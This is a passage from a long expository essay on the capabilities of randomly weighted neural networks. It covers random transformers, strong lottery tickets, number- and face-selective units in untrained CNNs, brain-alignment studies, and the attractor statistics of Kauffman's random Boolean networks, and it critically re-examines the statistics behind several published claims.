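Reservoir computing applies the same idea to sequences. The "reservoir" is typically a random recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and only the readout is trained. The feedback preserves traces of earlier inputs. For instance, computing the XOR of the current bit and the previous one requires a memory of the previous bit and a nonlinear mixture of the two, and a random reservoir can provide both. The network's design also matters here. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) cites work in which a random LSTM, a recurrent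 network with built-in memory cells, predicted time series that traditional reservoirs could not.

### Random transformers

A transformer with random weights often needs more than a trained readout. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of small transformers at random values and trained the readout and the embeddings. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token and position at the input. The table shows accuracy for transformers with two layers and 1,024 signals per position.

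| Task | Only the readout trained | Embeddings and readout trained | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders after division by 199 | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding the value that followed an earlier marker | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognising balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The random layers could therefore already combine signals in the ways these tasks require, if the inputs were in a suitable form. It is less clear how much the random layers contributed to the solutions. For addition with remainders, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock, which is a large part of a solution. Training also adjusted more than 400,000 parameters to learn a table of 39,601 sums, though the transformers got sums right that were not in the training data.

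Random transformers also need to be wide. With 16 signals per position instead of 1,024, accuracy on addition with remainders was 1.3%, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained transformer of the same size. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to the number of dimensions a task needs. They argue that a wide random network contains many small groups of directions in which it happens to do something useful, and that the embeddings steer the signals into one of them. When random transformers had to imitate other small transformers, their errors rose sharply as the targets widened from 12 to 32 dimensions.

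Random transformers did poorly on tasks that require storing many facts. A fully trained transformer memorised 80.5% of 262,144 arbitrary associations, while a random one memorised 4.5%. The random transformer had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored only a seventh as much information in each.

On simple children's stories, the best random transformer had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 after full training. A loss of 2.64 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next token from 14 equally likely options, and a loss of 1.35 to choosing from 4. The random transformer's text was mostly grammatical but often made no sense.

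### Training only the threshold terms

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, left all the weights random and trained only the hidden units' threshold terms, called biases. They proved that a wide enough ReLU network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs.

The proof uses the threshold terms to turn units off. A very negative threshold term keeps a ReLU unit at zero for every input in the range, which effectively removes it. If the layer is wide enough, some of its random units will nearly match those of a small network that performs the task, and the threshold terms can turn off all the others.

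The required width is enormous, though. If each of a unit's ten weights must fall within a window covering 1% of its range, only one random unit in 10²⁰ will work. Williams and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as proof that a suitable network exists, not as an estimate of how wide it must be.

In practice, much narrower layers worked. The experiments used one set of random weights with 32,000 hidden units for seven tasks with small greyscale pictures, mostly of handwritten characters, and trained separate threshold terms for each task. This meant adjusting 32,000 numbers per task, compared with about 25 million in full training. Accuracy was similar to that of fully trained networks on six of the seven tasks.

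When both networks had the same number of trained values, the network with random weights did slightly worse, except at very small sizes, where it did better. It was also far wider, with 5,000 hidden units for 5,000 trained values, compared with about six in a fully trained network.

### Choosing among random values

In Aladago and Torresani's main experiment, each connection had several possible weights, all random and fixed. Gradient descent learned a score for each weight, and the network always used the highest-scoring weight for each connection.

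Accuracy on MNIST rose from about 10% to 97.0% with two values per connection, and reached 98.2% with eight. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network with eight values per connection outperformed the same network trained conventionally. A larger network scored 91.7%, slightly below the 92.6% it reached with conventional training.

Aladago and Torresani give a simple argument for why good combinations exist. Let q be the chance that one random network is good. If a network has n connections with K values each, there are Kⁿ combinations, and the chance that none is good is roughly

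(1 − q)^(Kⁿ).

Their MNIST network has 266,200 connections, so choosing between two values for each gives about 10⁸⁰¹³⁴ combinations. If the combinations were independent, a good one would almost certainly exist even if only one random network in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ were good. They aren't independent, because they share values, but with so many combinations available, finding a good one reveals little about a typical random network.

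Picking one of two values for each connection can also carry more information than the training labels contain. The choice is one bit per connection, or 266,200 bits in all, while the labels of the 51,000 training digits contain about 169,000 bits. The selected networks didn't look like ordinary draws, because the search increasingly chose large values even though the random values were spread evenly over their range.

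Pruning is a similar choice, in which each connection keeps its random weight or gets a weight of zero. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan and colleagues pruned a large random network to find a subnetwork that classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as ResNet-34, a trained network with more weights. Researchers call such subnetworks "strong lottery tickets". The subnetworks in the ordinary lottery ticket hypothesis still need training.

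The proofs that strong lottery tickets exist rely on sums of random numbers. For example, if we need a weight of 0.5 and have the random numbers 0.62, −0.31, 0.17, −0.85 and 0.44, we can keep the first three, which sum to 0.48. Five numbers have 32 subsets and twenty have over a million, so the best approximation improves quickly as we add numbers.

In a network, each of these numbers is the product of two random weights in successive layers, so earlier proofs needed two random layers to imitate one trained layer. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, showed that attention doesn't need the extra layer, because it already multiplies pairs of weight matrices. In their experiments, the error of the best approximation fell tenfold for about every 38 units of added width. They extended the proof to whole transformers,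 but only those without normalisation layers.

Subnetworks pruned from random GPT-2 models to predict Wikipedia text came closer to trained models when some of the attention weights started out about 2.8 times as large as usual. The distribution of the random weights therefore affects how good a subnetwork pruning can find.

However, these theorems give no reason to think that random networks favour good solutions. Otsuka and colleagues proved that a wide random attention layer contains an approximation to *any* target of a given size whose weights are within set limits, whether or not that target is useful. Any preference for one target over another comes from the choice of what to prune.

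### Searching for the wiring

Gaier and Ha searched for wirings that work without training individual weights. They started with very small networks and repeatedly added units or connections, or changed activation functions. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tested each wiring with six different values of that weight, and favoured wirings that had few connections and did well on average across the six values. Three of the tasks were swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, and driving a racing car. The table compares the scores with those of ordinary networks, and higher scores are better.

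| Task and network | Every weight random | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, searched wiring | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, ordinary wiring | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking, searched wiring | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, ordinary wiring | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Racing, searched wiring | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Racing, ordinary wiring | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

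When all connections shared a single random weight, the searched wirings did far better than ordinary ones, but they failed when each connection had its own random weight. Gaier and Ha attribute this mainly to the signs of the weights. Suppose a signal has to pass through two connections to push the cart back to the middle of the track. With a shared weight w, the signal is multiplied by w², which is positive whether w is positive or negative. With two independent weights, the product is negative half the time, which pushes the cart the wrong way.

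They had first tried to find wirings that worked with a separate random weight on each connection. At one point this seemed to succeed, but a bug had given all the connections the same random weight.

Only one number in these networks is therefore random, and selection determined everything else. For the pole task alone, the search ran for 1,024 generations of 192 candidates, or nearly 200,000 wirings. The survey *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) describes the weights in such networks as fixed rather than randomised.

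The method also worked on MNIST, but less well than ordinary training. The searched wiring got 82.0% right on average with a random shared weight and 91.9% with the best shared weight. A plain linear classifier got 91.6%, and a small trained convolutional network got 99.3%.

*Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) later kept the weights random and used an evolutionary search to adjust the properties of individual units. The best score on the pole task was 892, close to the scores of fully trained networks. Reaching it took 396 adjusted parameters, whereas Gaier and Ha's ordinary network scored 918 with 71 trained weights. For this task, leaving the weights random did not reduce the number of values that selection had to set.

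## Do untrained vision networks resemble the brain?

Trained image-recognition networks partly resemble the visual parts of the brain. Some of their units respond to the same things as certain neurons, and researchers can partly predict a person's brain activity from a network's activity when both receive the same picture. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* (2020) points out that a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training, although the usual explanation for the resemblance was that training teaches networks visual features like those the brain has learned. Testing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the resemblance exists before any learning.

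The question also interests researchers who study newborns. Chicks can tell quantities apart without training, and infant primates prefer to look at face-like objects. If random connections produce units that respond to numbers or faces, these abilities may need less special wiring than they seem to.

### Units that prefer a number

Some neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, and their response weakens as the number gets further from it. Kim, Jang and colleagues reported in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) that 8.52% of the units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet were selective for number. Neuroscientists often use the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, as a rough model of the visual pathway. KAIST, the Korean institute where the team worked, attributes such abilities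 to the statistical complexity of layered random connections.

"Untrained" can mean two things here. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, so the weights kept the sizes that training gave them (*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, conference abstract). The 2021 article describes its networks as randomly initialised, meaning that their weights did not come from training.

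The trace of training left in the shuffled weights probably matters little here. AlexNet has ReLU units, and Teney and colleagues found that trained ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions after shuffling. Zhang and Wu (2020) also found, in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, that untrained networks contain units that pass a similar test for number selectivity.

Zhang and Wu meant this as a criticism of a 2019 paper by Nasr and colleagues, not as support. Nasr and colleagues had found number-selective units in a network trained to recognise objects. They used pictures with 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30. Since more dots usually means more ink, they made three sets of pictures. One had dots of random size and spacing, one kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and one used various shapes spread over an equal area. Each set had seven pictures for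 each number, making 336 pictures in total.

A unit counted as number-selective if it met three conditions:

- Its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01).
- Its response did not differ significantly between the three sets (p > 0.01).
- The effect of number did not differ significantly between the sets (p > 0.01).

In the trained network, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) in the last convolutional layer passed. When Zhang and Wu gave the same architecture new random weights, 12.8% passed. The average response curves of these untrained units looked like those of the monkey neurons.

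Zhang and Wu then made more pictures. With 20 per combination instead of seven, only about 2% of the trained network's units passed, and with 80 none did. The number of units that passed in the untrained network also fell rapidly. They concluded that the number-selective units were an artefact of testing a huge number of units with too few pictures.

### Why the units disappeared

Testing many units does produce false positives. A unit whose response does not depend on number still meets the first condition 1% of the time, so if all 37,632 units were like this, about 376 would pass by chance. (A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, put the false positives at 1% of the selected units, but the 1% applies to all the units tested.) Nasr and colleagues found nearly 10 times 376, and the untrained network had nearly 13 times 376. Chance therefore explains only a small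 part of either count.

It also cannot explain why the units disappeared. The test's false positive rate stays at 1% regardless of the number of pictures, so around 376 units should still have appeared with 80 pictures per combination. The cause must be the other two conditions, which a unit passes when the test fails to find a difference. With few pictures, the test often misses real differences.

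Suppose a unit responds slightly more to one set of pictures than to another, by 0.2 standard deviations of its response. With seven pictures for each of the 16 numbers, each set has 112 pictures. The uncertainty in the difference between two sets is then

√(2/112) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations,

so the real difference is only about 1.5 times the uncertainty. A test at the 1% level would miss it about 86% of the time, and the unit would count as unaffected by the type of picture. With 80 pictures per number, each set has 1,280 pictures. The uncertainty drops to 0.04, and the test would miss the difference less than 1% of the time.

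So most of the units probably responded to the number of dots, but also to something else that differed between the sets, such as the dots' size or spacing. The original analysis treated a lack of evidence for any effect of these other differences as evidence that there was none.

Zhang and Wu's conclusion that no number-selective units exist is too strong. With enough pictures, even a unit that responds strongly to number and only very weakly to dot size will fail their test. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for effect sizes and suggested checking whether a trained readout could distinguish the numbers using the whole layer's activity. That would be a better test of number sense than counting selective units.

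Some networks have units that pass the strict test. Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units were number-selective. With 100 pictures per combination, about 60% were still number-selective. But this network had trained on all three sets of pictures, so it had learned to ignore the differences between them rather than size in general. When the dots varied 50% more in size than in training, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to about 64%, and to 36% for pictures with 30 dots.

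Random networks have many units whose response varies with the number of dots, but this evidence does not show that any of them respond to number alone.

### Units that prefer faces

The evidence on faces is stronger. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights from a normal distribution and removed its final classification layers. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with similar brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (p < 0.001).

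Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed, or about 0.6%. By chance, about 43 units would show a difference at this level, and only half of those would favour faces. The units are not independent, because they come from only 256 filters, each applied at 169 positions. This dependence makes the number of false positives vary more between networks but does not change the average.

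Baek and colleagues also tested the selected units on four sets of new faces, including computer-generated ones. The units again responded more to faces, which false positives would not do. The first two layers had hardly any face-selective units, no more than expected by chance, so the selectivity seems to need several layers.

The units also responded to more than eyes or skin texture, since their response was weaker when the parts of a face were scrambled or only its texture remained. They also responded less to upside-down faces, as in monkeys. On average, the units were about as selective as 158 neurons recorded in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects.

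Some of the other checks are weaker evidence than they appear. Baek and colleagues varied the width of the weight distribution from 5% to 200% of its usual value and found roughly the same number of face-selective units. But AlexNet is a ReLU network, so changing the size of its weights could hardly have affected the result.

They also reconstructed the picture that each unit responds to most, and for face-selective units it looked somewhat like a face. One of the two methods used an image generator trained on photographs, which could have added some of the realism. The other method built pictures from light and dark blobs, so it does not have this problem. But they measured resemblance against the same 200 faces they had used to select the units. When units are chosen for responding strongly to certain pictures, the picture each one responds to most will tend to resemble those pictures.

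### Faces are not special

Random networks also have units selective for other objects. In one comparison, Baek and colleagues found 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. When they tested the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found selective units for 39 of them, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower.

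Baek and colleagues suggest that these objects have simple shapes that are easy to tell from others. Pictures of such an object produce similar responses in the last layer, so they form a tight cluster away from other pictures. A unit's random weights in effect define a random direction in the space of these responses, and the unit responds most to whatever lies furthest along it. Many directions separate a tight, distant cluster from the rest, but almost none separate a category that is scattered among the others. Across the 39 categories, cluster tightness had a correlation of 0.585 with the number of selective units.

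This looks like a visual version of simplicity bias. The random network is biased toward categories that are easy to separate, and faces, which matter a great deal to primates, happen to be among them. The network has no such head start on the 961 ImageNet categories for which it lacks selective units.

Detecting faces also requires a way to interpret the responses of face-selective units, so Baek and colleagues trained a classifier on the units' responses to 40 pictures from each category. The classifier did nearly as well with the 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units in the layer. It also worked with units selective for other objects, but failed with units that were not selective for anything. The random network provided useful signals, but people chose which units to use, and the classifier had to be trained to use them.

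Training the whole network could strengthen or weaken the initial preference. Training on photographs with added faces left fewer face-selective units, but those units were more selective, and face detection improved. Training on photographs with almost no faces made both selectivity and detection worse than in the untrained network. This fits an experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face areas. Selectivity also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains many faces but has no category for them. A useful bias in the random network may therefore not last if training does not reinforce it.

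### A sense of beauty?

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim about facial beauty. They used an image generator to make more than 10,000 faces with graded levels of beauty, and volunteers checked that the faces looked natural. Petrova (2026) reports in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training* that some units in an AlexNet with random weights responded selectively to particular levels of beauty.

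The same happened with other random weights and with another architecture, VGG-16. A simple algorithm trained on these units could judge which of two faces was more attractive, and it did better when the difference in attractiveness was larger. It also worked on 200 photographs of real people from different racial backgrounds. Scrambling the faces' details or layout showed that the units needed both.

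Shu and colleagues traced the selectivity to earlier layers, where the response of some units rose steadily with beauty and that of others fell. A later unit can combine such signals into a preference for any level. Suppose it receives a constant signal of 2 and subtracts the outputs of one falling and one rising unit:

| Level of beauty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling unit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
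| Rising unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 − falling − rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The combined unit prefers level 3. With random weights, some units will happen to combine their inputs in roughly this way.

This mechanism is not specific to beauty. If faces gradually become rounder, or dots more numerous, some random units will respond more and others less. The generator produced the levels of beauty by systematically changing the faces, so the levels must differ physically, and a random network can pick up such differences. The trained algorithm then supplied the information about which end of the scale people find attractive. To establish a bias toward beauty, a study would have to show that random networks have more units that track beauty than units that track other changes of similar size, such as changes in age or face width.

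### How to score a whole network

Selective units are a small part of a network, and researchers have to search for them. A broader approach is to measure how well all the units together predict brain activity. The brain data often come from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures.

For each voxel, a regression looks for a weighted sum of the network's units that matches the voxel's responses. Let X be a table of the network's responses, with one row per picture and one column per unit. Let Y be a similar table for the brain, with one column per voxel. The regression chooses the table of weights W that minimises

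‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the regression from fitting noise when there are many units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The score is the correlation R between predicted and measured responses to pictures that were not used to fit W. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. For example, if a voxel's responses to four new pictures are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the predictions are 2, 1, 4 and 3, R = 0.6. The square of R is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, in this case 36%. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1.

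This regression is a trained readout like those in the previous section, but it predicts brain activity instead of object names. A high score means that weighted sums of the network's units can reproduce the brain's responses, even if no single unit behaves like a neuron. A wider random network gives the regression more signals to combine, which can raise its score.

Another method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitting. It calculates how different the network's responses are for each pair of pictures, does the same for the brain's responses, and correlates the two sets of differences. With 720 pictures, there are 258,840 pairs. A network scores well if pictures that produce similar responses in the network also produce similar brain activity.

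### Convolutional networks before training

In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) used regression to compare dozens of randomly weighted networks with brain data. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they tested fully connected networks, transformers and convolutional networks, and made the last layer of each wider and wider. The brain data came from single neurons in macaque visual areas V4 and IT, and from human fMRI scans.

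Fully connected networks and transformers improved a little as they became wider, but convolutional networks improved far more. The best convolutional networks sometimes predicted monkey IT about as well as an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In humans, they came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its score in higher ones. Fully connected networks and transformers remained much weaker even with the same number of units in the last layer, so giving the regression more features cannot fully explain the convolutional networks' gains.

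In the successful networks, the channels became smaller and more numerous from layer to layer. A channel is the map produced by applying one filter across the whole picture. Pooling shrinks the maps, and using more filters increases their number. For example, a colour picture of 200 × 200 pixels has three channels and 120,000 numbers. The last layer might have 5 × 5 positions and 10,000 channels, which makes 250,000 numbers, but these mostly describe what is in each large region and record only roughly where it is.

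Two changes to the networks show what else matters:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the ReLU activation functions | Scores dropped sharply, and widening the network no longer helped |
| Rearranging the pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a small patch | Scores dropped, and widening the network helped less |

The first result makes sense because, without a nonlinear step, every layer computes only weighted sums of the pixels, so extra units mostly repeat what the regression could already get from the existing ones. The second result suggests that locality matters. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same edge, surface or texture, so a filter that covers a small patch can respond to these features even if its weights are random.

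Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, conclude that structure alone can help to explain the match between brains and models. They are right to claim only that it helps. AlexNet is an old network, so 70% of its score is not 70% of what the best current models can predict. The best untrained network was also much worse than the trained AlexNet at classifying scenes with a trained readout, despite its resemblance to the brain.

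The weaker match in higher areas of the human brain agrees with a doctoral thesis by Farahat (2025). According to one of its chapter titles, sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. Responses in late areas probably depend more on the meaning of a picture and on feedback from other parts of the brain.

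Zhang and Wu mention that the discovery of "simple" and "complex" cells in early visual cortex inspired the convolutional design. Simple cells respond to an edge at one position, and complex cells respond to it over a wider area, much like filters followed by pooling. So even when a convolutional network is untrained and its weights are random, people copied part of its structure from the brain.

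### What training adds

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from pictures without labels. They varied the models' size, amount of training and kind of training pictures, then compared the models with fMRI scans of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four others. MEG tracks brain activity from one moment to the next.

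The largest model had an average correlation (R) of 0.03 across voxels before training and 0.09 after training, with 0.45 in the best voxel. The untrained model had a third of the final correlation but explained only about a ninth as much variation, because explained variation depends on R². The score reached half its final value after about 2% of training, which was already some 800 million images.

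Training also made the order of the layers match the order of visual processing in the brain. In the trained model, early layers best predicted early visual areas and the first moments of the brain's response, and late layers best predicted later ones. The correlation between a layer's position and the timing of the matching brain activity was 0.96. In the untrained model, both relationships were if anything reversed, with the deepest layers best at predicting the earliest, simplest responses.

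The kind of picture also made a difference. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one model on ten million images each, using everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more, so some of the gain must come from features common to many kinds of image. Everyday photographs still gave the highest scores, including in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

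By comparison, size had a small effect. Trained models with 21 million to 1.1 billion weights had scores from 0.096 to 0.107.

This result is compatible with Kazemian and colleagues' findings, even though training tripled the correlation, because DINOv3 is a transformer and untrained transformers also did poorly in their experiments. "Architecture" in the Meta study mainly means model size within the DINOv3 family, so the study provides little evidence about the advantage of convolutional networks. Raugel and colleagues also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other models, two of them convolutional. The trained versions consistently scored higher, while the untrained ones differed more from one another.

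Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues had earlier found something similar in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. All nine architectures they tested predicted human IT well after training and fitting to brain data. Architecture thus seems to matter most before training, and much less once networks have learned from enough pictures.

### Could brightness explain the match?

A network can also match the brain for trivial reasons. If V1 responds differently to bright and dark pictures, any network whose responses depend on brightness will score as somewhat similar to it.

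This is a problem for a claim in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026). Leutenegger compared a small convolutional network with random weights to copies trained by four different learning rules, including backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the steps for gradient descent. In a similarity analysis using fMRI data from three people, the untrained network scored 0.053 in V1 and the network trained by backpropagation scored 0.022.

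Each picture's overall brightness, a single number, scored 0.054. The untrained network may therefore have matched V1 without any features more brain-like than brightness. The network's score was also about as high as the agreement among the three people's V1 data (0.051), so reaching that level is weak evidence that it resembles V1.

The untrained network's advantage over the trained one also depends on how the two are compared. Training used images of 32 × 32 pixels, but the comparison used images of 224 × 224. At the training resolution, the two networks scored almost the same, 0.045 and 0.046. In a later analysis, the trained network was slightly ahead when all units were rescaled to vary by the same amount, and also when regression was used. With a different measure of distance, the untrained network stayed ahead. Leutenegger has since added a note to the paper saying that its central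 result is not robust to such choices.

One difference in favour of training remained after the rescaling. In the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to object shapes, the network trained by backpropagation scored 0.008 and the untrained one scored −0.003. Both scores are tiny, but agreement between people was also low, at 0.018.

Training does not always make a network more brain-like. One of the other learning rules, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections. The network trained this way classified 38.8% of test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for the untrained network, but its V1 score of 0.009 was the lowest of all. It also started from larger random weights, which may partly explain the low score.

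Brightness cannot account for all of Kazemian and colleagues' results. Rearranging the pixels lowered the scores, even though it leaves a picture's overall brightness unchanged. Fully connected networks did worse than convolutional ones, despite receiving the same information about brightness. The convolutional networks must have responded to some local structure, but this could be fairly generic, such as how many edges and how much texture each part of the picture contains. That would fit with their good results in early visual areas and their poor classification of scenes.

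### Searching for brain-like designs

If the architecture matters so much before training, one can search for architectures that match the brain without training. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that kept the weights of convolutional networks random and favoured designs that matched brain data well. The resulting networks matched the data better than networks trained to classify pictures, on both regression and similarity analysis.

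Like Gaier and Ha's search for wirings, this search selects the design instead of the weights. It shows that a network can score highly without trained weights, but the networks it found are not typical of convolutional networks with random weights. The search chose designs for their match to the brain data, whereas the trained networks had learned to classify pictures and matched the brain only as a by-product.

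The searched networks also developed a clear hierarchy from layer to layer, which DINOv3 acquired only through training. Designs selected to match late visual areas also became competitive after ordinary supervised training. Saxe and colleagues had seen a similar link between untrained and trained performance in classification.

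## How do real biological networks compare with random ones?

Unlike an artificial network, which engineers can examine before they train it, a cell's gene network can't be examined as it was before natural selection, so biologists compare the evolved network with random ones. The oldest comparison of this kind concerns how gene activity changes over time.

### Kauffman's random Boolean networks

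In 1969, Stuart Kauffman modelled a cell's genes as a random Boolean network. Each of the N genes is either on or off and receives input from K randomly chosen genes. A random rule determines whether the gene will be on or off at the next step for every combination of inputs. All the genes update at the same time, and their connections and rules never change.

N genes have 2ᴺ possible states. Each state leads to exactly one next state, so the network must eventually revisit a state and then repeat the same cycle. This cycle is an attractor, and the states that lead to it form its basin. For example, if two genes copy each other, the states 00 and 11 never change, while 01 and 10 alternate, which makes three attractors.

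Kauffman proposed that cell types are attractors. A nerve cell and a skin cell have the same genes, but different genes are active in each. *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (Bornholdt and Kauffman, 2019) describes an experiment in which two different treatments turned the same kind of cell into one type of white blood cell. Gene activity first took two different courses and then converged on one pattern, as expected if that pattern is an attractor.

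In Kauffman's simulations of networks where each gene has two inputs (K = 2), the length and number of attractors seemed to grow only as the square root of N, the number of genes. A network of 100,000 genes would cycle through about 316 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Kauffman saw these short cycles as "order for free". When every gene has inputs from all the others, the cycles are about 2^(N/2) steps long. With 200 genes and a million steps per second, one cycle would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, some three million times the age of the universe.

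### The boundary between order and chaos

Whether a random Boolean network is orderly depends on whether small changes die out or spread. Let p be the probability that a rule outputs 1 for a given combination of inputs. If we flip one gene, every gene that receives input from it uses a different entry in its rule. The old and new entries differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A gene sends its output to K others on average, so one flipped gene changes about 2Kp(1 − p) genes at the next step.

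If this number is below 1, changes die out and the network is ordered. If it is above 1, they spread and the network is chaotic. The boundary between the two is the critical condition:

2Kp(1 − p) = 1.

| Inputs per gene (K) | Chance of a 1 (p) | Genes changed at the next step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | critical |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | chaotic |
| 4 | 0.146 or 0.854 | 1 | critical |
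| 4 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.72 | ordered |

Order is therefore not a general property of random Boolean networks. When p is 0.5, every network with more than two inputs per gene is chaotic, and the more inputs each gene has, the further p must be from 0.5 to prevent chaos. Kauffman's networks, with K = 2, were on the boundary between order and chaos.

The kinds of rules in the draw matter too. Two of the 16 possible rules for two inputs are constant, which means the gene ignores its inputs. Kauffman ran simulations with all 16 rules and with only the 14 that are not constant, and found order both times. Lynch proved in *Critical Points for Random Boolean Networks* that the two ensembles differ. With all 16 rules, one flipped gene changes one other on average, and almost all genes settle and almost all changes die out within a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of N.

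Without the constant rules, the average rises to 8/7, and by Lynch's formula about 24% of single-gene changes are still spreading after that time. The proof covers only this early period, so the network may still settle later, as it did in Kauffman's simulations. But the quick settling depends on constant rules, which the first ensemble gives to one gene in eight. Because these genes are frozen from the start, the first ensemble already contains some of the order it is meant to explain.

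### What happened to the square-root law

The square-root law for the number of attractors lasted about thirty years. Knowing which genes matter in the long run helps explain why it failed. In a critical network, most genes end up frozen. Bastolla and Parisi found in *The Modular Structure of Kauffman Networks* that the number of genes that still influence the long-term behaviour grows only as the square root of N, and that these genes form separate modules that do not affect one another.

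Separate modules multiply the number of attractors. A loop of four genes in which each copies the one before it has six attractors, and a similar loop of three genes has four. Together, the seven genes have 24 attractors. The longest has 12 states because 12 is the least common multiple of 4 and 3.

Samuelsson and Troein (2003) proved in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks* that for K = 2 with all 16 rules, the average number of attractors grows faster than any power of N, and therefore faster than the square root of N. Lynch cites a proof that the same is true of the average cycle length in that ensemble.

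The results are more exact for critical networks with K = 1, where each gene either copies or reverses its single input. No gene has a constant rule, so every change passes to the next gene. *Number and length of attractors in a critical Kauffman model* proved that the average number and average length of attractors grow faster than any power of N here too. Fink and Sheldon (2023), in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, then found that the average number grows as (2/√e)ᴺ, or about 1.213ᴺ, which is roughly a tenfold increase for every 12 genes added.

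Averages can mislead, though. If 999 networks have cycles of 10 states and one has a cycle of a million, the average is about 1,010, which describes none of them. Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one*, proved that something like this happens with K = 1. In every such network, the average attractor length is between 0.32 and 2 times the smallest number that all the loop lengths divide. This number is 12 in the example above, where the average length is 128/24, or about 5.3. Across random networks, the lengths grow at three different rates:

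| Networks | Approximate growth of attractor length |
|---|---|
| Typical | exp[(ln N)²/8] |
| Average over all networks | exp[N^(1/3)] |
| Longest possible | exp[√(N ln N)] |

Rare networks with extremely long cycles account for most of the average cycle length, and a simulation that samples a few thousand networks will probably miss them. The typical length is much shorter, but it also eventually outgrows any fixed power of N.

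Bornholdt and Kauffman defend the original law. They argue that most of the extra attractors have tiny basins, which the 1969 simulations missed, and that noise in a real cell's chemistry would soon push it out of such a basin. In two studies from 2005, the number of attractors again grew roughly as the square root of N when genes updated at irregular times or when noise was present.

In the K = 1 model without noise, however, there are no large basins for a simulation to find. In *Permutation order governs basin entropy in critical one-input Boolean networks*, Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) calculated that the uncertainty about which attractor a random starting state will reach is roughly one bit for each gene on a loop. In a network of 10,000 genes, about 125 are on loops. These genes have 2¹²⁵ states, or about 4 × 10³⁷, and typical attractors are so short that there must be more than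 10³⁰ attractors. The square-root law would give 100. If noise does reduce the number to roughly the number of cell types, then noise accounts for much of the order, and the random wiring for less of it.

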